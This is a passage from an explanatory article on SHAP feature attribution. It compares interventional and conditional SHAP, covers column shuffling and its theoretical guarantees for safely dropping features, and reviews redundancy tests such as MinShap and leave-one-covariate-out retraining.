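- If feature 1 joins first, x2 comes from the four data points. The outputs are 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −1, so feature 1 subtracts 1.
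- If feature 2 joins first, the average output stays at 0. Feature 1 then raises it to 1, so it adds 1.

Feature 1 therefore gets 0 and feature 2 gets the full +1. At (−1,0), feature 2 gets −1, and at the other two points both features get 0. Feature 1 has a global score of 0 even though it determines every output in the data, and feature 2 has a global score of 0.5.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) describes similar failures for single predictions. In some classifiers, a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a higher score than the most influential one, even when the SHAP values are exact.

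All these examples are constructed, and a model trained on real data may rarely behave this way. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) write that a causal Shapley value (a related version based on interventions) of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, because contributions can cancel, but they know of no evidence that this is common. A misleadingly low score can also be produced on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers made an unfair algorithm look fair by using the model's outputs on inputs outside the data.

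### The extended distribution

The solution is to include the missing combinations. In the extended distribution, each feature keeps its own distribution, but all features are independent. In the first example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are then equally likely. The extended support is the set of all combinations that can occur under this distribution.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that a model ignores a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there. This holds whether the background is the original data or the extended distribution.

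With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Let m1(x1) be the average output when only feature 1 is known, and m2(x2) the average when only feature 2 is known. Then

φ(1) = 1/2 · [ m1(x1) − base value + f(x1,x2) − m2(x2) ]

If this is zero everywhere,

f(x1,x2) = m2(x2) + base value − m1(x1)

If we hold x1 fixed and average both sides over x2, the left side becomes m1(x1) and the right side becomes a constant minus m1(x1). So m1(x1) is half that constant for every x1, and f depends only on x2. The averaging pairs each x1 with every x2, including pairs that never occur in the data, so SHAP values of zero on the data alone are not enough to prove this.

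For M features, the SHAP value is A − B, where A is a weighted average of the outputs v(S) for groups that include the feature, and B is the same average for groups without it. B never depends on the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A doesn't depend on the feature either. The remaining step of the proof is to show that A can be independent of the feature only if the model is too.

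This follows if the operation that turns a model into A can be reversed. A includes the full model's output with weight 1/M, and the other terms cannot cancel it. To prove this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that all the averaging operations can be written as triangular matrices with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. Every diagonal entry in the matrix for A is then at least 1/M, so the matrix is invertible. The hard part is finding such a form, because the result can depend on the order of the averaging steps when features are correlated. The proof uses Lie algebras, a tool for studying operations whose order matters.

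### Small scores and column shuffling

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, but Theorem 11 covers small scores for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε, then the mean squared difference between the original model and some model without that feature is less than M²ε. For this bound to hold, both the background data and the points to explain must come from the extended distribution.

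Theorem 12 gives a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the sampling method from the first section. It adds a term for the error from using a finite sample, but it doesn't require KernelSHAP's estimates to be close to the true SHAP values. The procedure is simple:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled table as the background.
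3. Average their absolute values.

In the first example, this raises feature 1's score from 0 to 1 and feature 2's from 0.5 to 1. In the second, both features score 0.5.

The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features, a score of 0.0001 ensures only that the mean squared difference is below 0.01, or a typical difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the guarantee is not useful for scores above 0.0025. With 54 features, that cutoff drops to about 0.00009.

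The proof contains a sharper bound that uses the root mean square instead:

typical difference ≤ M × root mean square SHAP

where the typical difference is also a root mean square. With ten features and a root mean square of 0.01, this again gives 0.1. The first example reaches the bound exactly. After shuffling, feature 1's root mean square is 1, and the best model without it is wrong by 2 at each of the four combinations.

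These bounds apply to the average over shuffled rows, and only a small share of those rows may be real combinations. With ten identical yes-or-no features, for instance, only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations occur in the real data. A replacement model could then be accurate on average and still fail on the real data. The exact result in Theorem 6 doesn't have this weakness, because the extended support includes all the real data.

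Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as the first choice for eliminating features and say that better methods exist. They aim to make a common practice safer. They list ten recent scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP, and observe that researchers mostly use it to choose features for closer study and are cautious about discarding any.

### Shuffling data in date order

Shuffling columns separately can pair July's temperature with January's price. If a model uses several lags, the shuffling also breaks up each variable's history. A shuffled row might have inflation at 9% one month, 1% the next and 8% the month after, even if inflation never moved that fast in the data.

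The shuffled rows no longer correspond to dates, so their SHAP values cannot show contributions over time. These values show whether the model would respond to a feature under some combination of observed values, not how the feature affected past forecasts. An analyst should therefore use the shuffled table only to decide which features to drop, and use the original table for charts and rankings of past contributions.

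A less disruptive option is to treat each variable's whole set of lags as one player and shuffle these histories as blocks. Each variable then keeps a plausible past, although the histories of different variables still won't match one another. The proof should still hold, since it doesn't require a feature to be a single number. The result would show whether the analyst can drop the whole variable, but not whether they can drop a particular lag.

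The guarantee has two further limits for forecasts. The extended support contains only values that have already occurred, so the guarantee does not cover a price of 250 cents if the kiosk has never charged more than 200. Theorem 12 also assumes that the original rows are independent, which monthly observations usually are not.

### How conditional SHAP shares credit

Conditional SHAP avoids the zeros in both examples because it never uses the missing combinations. In the first example, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets half of the difference from the base value, which is −0.25 at (0,0) and +0.25 at (1,1). In the second, feature 1 gets the whole difference.

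As the first section showed, the drawback of conditional SHAP is that it also credits features the model doesn't use. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove that if m features all reveal the same information and the model uses only one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit. This is because whichever feature joins first provides all the information, and each is equally likely to be first.

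Splitting credit among redundant features can change a ranking even when the model stays the same. Over the kiosk's first three dates, temperature had a mean absolute SHAP of about 57 cones and price about 27. If the table also lists the temperature in Fahrenheit and in kelvins, conditional SHAP gives each of the three versions about 19 cones, and price ranks first. Mohseni and colleagues tested this by adding redundant features to the data for fixed malware detectors, and credit shifted away from the features the detectors used, closely matching the 1/m formula.

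An unused feature's contribution can even change sign. Suppose the kiosk's data include school holidays, which the model ignores. If the temperature averages 24 degrees on holidays and 18 overall, the 6-degree difference corresponds to 60 cones, and conditional SHAP gives the holiday feature half of that, or +30, on each holiday. In a place where the holidays fall in winter and average 12 degrees, the same model would give −30. In economic data, a change in how two indicators move together could therefore reverse the sign of a contribution even if the model stays the same.

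### The case for each version

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that researchers once treated interventional SHAP as an easy approximation to conditional SHAP. Many now prefer it in its own right because it always assigns zero to a feature the model doesn't use. This makes it suitable for an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

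The main objection is that the model has to make predictions for impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data of a person who has never married but is listed as a husband. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Sarpong and Commey report that other researchers favour conditional SHAP in risk management for this reason, since interventional SHAP can give implausibly large contributions to highly correlated features.

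Column shuffling makes the problem worse, because even the known features in a row may form an unrealistic combination. Borgonovo and colleagues would therefore object to the step that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Proving that a model ignores a feature requires checking unusual combinations too. But a high score after shuffling may come entirely from combinations that will never occur, so it is weak evidence that the feature matters in practice.

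An explanation can be easy to understand even if it relies on unrealistic combinations of feature values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested a version of SHAP that draws each absent feature separately, which can produce such combinations, and analysts rated it the clearest.

Conditional SHAP is more useful than interventional SHAP for studying the information in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, in which a lender's decisions use a proxy for race. If the model uses postcodes but not race, interventional SHAP gives race a score of zero. Conditional SHAP may give race a nonzero score, which could alert an auditor to the proxy.

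Frye and colleagues' income model for census data depended more directly on marital status than on relationship within the household. Interventional SHAP reflected this, while conditional SHAP gave the two features equal credit because they are closely correlated. The researchers then changed the order in which features are added, so that age, sex, native country and race always came before features they can influence, such as education and occupation. This change raised sex from a fairly small conditional value to the largest value of any feature.

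*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise, an interventional version that stays close to the data. Another option is to change the model. In the gene experiment from the first section, Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Using interventional SHAP, they found more of the relevant genes with this model than with the lasso.

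Neither interventional nor conditional SHAP directly tests whether a feature is needed. Interventional SHAP is usually the better choice for charting how a forecasting model used its inputs, as long as the analyst checks how often the inputs move together.

### Testing for redundancy

A feature can be redundant and still have a high score. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the model is f = x1/2 + x2/2. Interventional SHAP gives both features the same credit, although a new model could use either one alone.

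Zheng and Raskutti give the example of a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome, with noise added at each step. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 don't help predict the outcome. But if Shapley values are calculated from the variance that each group of features explains, x1 gets 1/3, x2 gets 5/6 and x3 gets 11/6. The first two are above zero because x2 helps whenever x3 is absent, and x1 helps when both x2 and x3 are absent. Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, replaces the average over groups with the smallest amount a feature adds to any group. This gives 0, 0 and 1, so only x3 is kept.

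MinShap relies on the assumption that a feature that adds nothing to one group of features adds nothing to any larger group. This fails if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, so MinShap would give both a score of 0, even though together they determine it.

Another approach is to redraw one feature and measure the average squared change in the model's output. Squared changes cannot cancel. Borgonovo and colleagues distinguish between drawing the new value freely and drawing it in line with the other features. Applied to feature 1 in the two examples above, the measures give:

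| Measure for feature 1 | Data at (0,0) and (1,1) | Data at (±1,0) and (0,±1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, original data | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, shuffled columns | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute conditional SHAP | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average squared change, free redraw | 8 | 3 |
| Average squared change, redraw in line with feature 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last measure is zero when feature 1 is redundant in the data and positive when it is not. However, it requires realistic values, which are difficult to draw. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to have a normal distribution, predict it from the others and shuffle the prediction errors. This works exactly if the transformed features are jointly normal. It would not work in the second example, where the best prediction of x1 is always 0, so shuffling the errors is the same as drawing x1 without regard to the other features.

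Choosing the order in which features join can also help with time series. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. Ordinary Shapley values were substantial throughout the recording. When earlier steps always joined first, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after 25 steps, so later steps added little. The running total of these values closely matched the accuracy of separate models trained only on the signal up to each step. An analyst could reverse the order, letting the most recent values join first, to find out whether a forecasting model needs its oldest lags.

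The most direct test is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors on new data. This method is called LOCO (leave one covariate out). Raskutti and colleagues point out that the result depends on the type of model. If the outcome is x1² and the table contains both x1 and x1², a linear model needs the squared column, while a more flexible model could predict the outcome from x1 alone.

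Low scores can also depend on chance, since retraining a model can reorder correlated features. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), this happens in boosted trees because the choice between such features is almost arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay stable after retraining and rank every feature. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

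Dropping several low-ranked features at once is risky. If ten nearly identical indicators share the credit for one strong signal, each may fall below the threshold, and removing all ten would remove the signal. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) tests can also miss this, because performance barely drops when the model is retrained without just one of them. It is safer to remove one feature, retrain, and retest the remaining features before removing the next.
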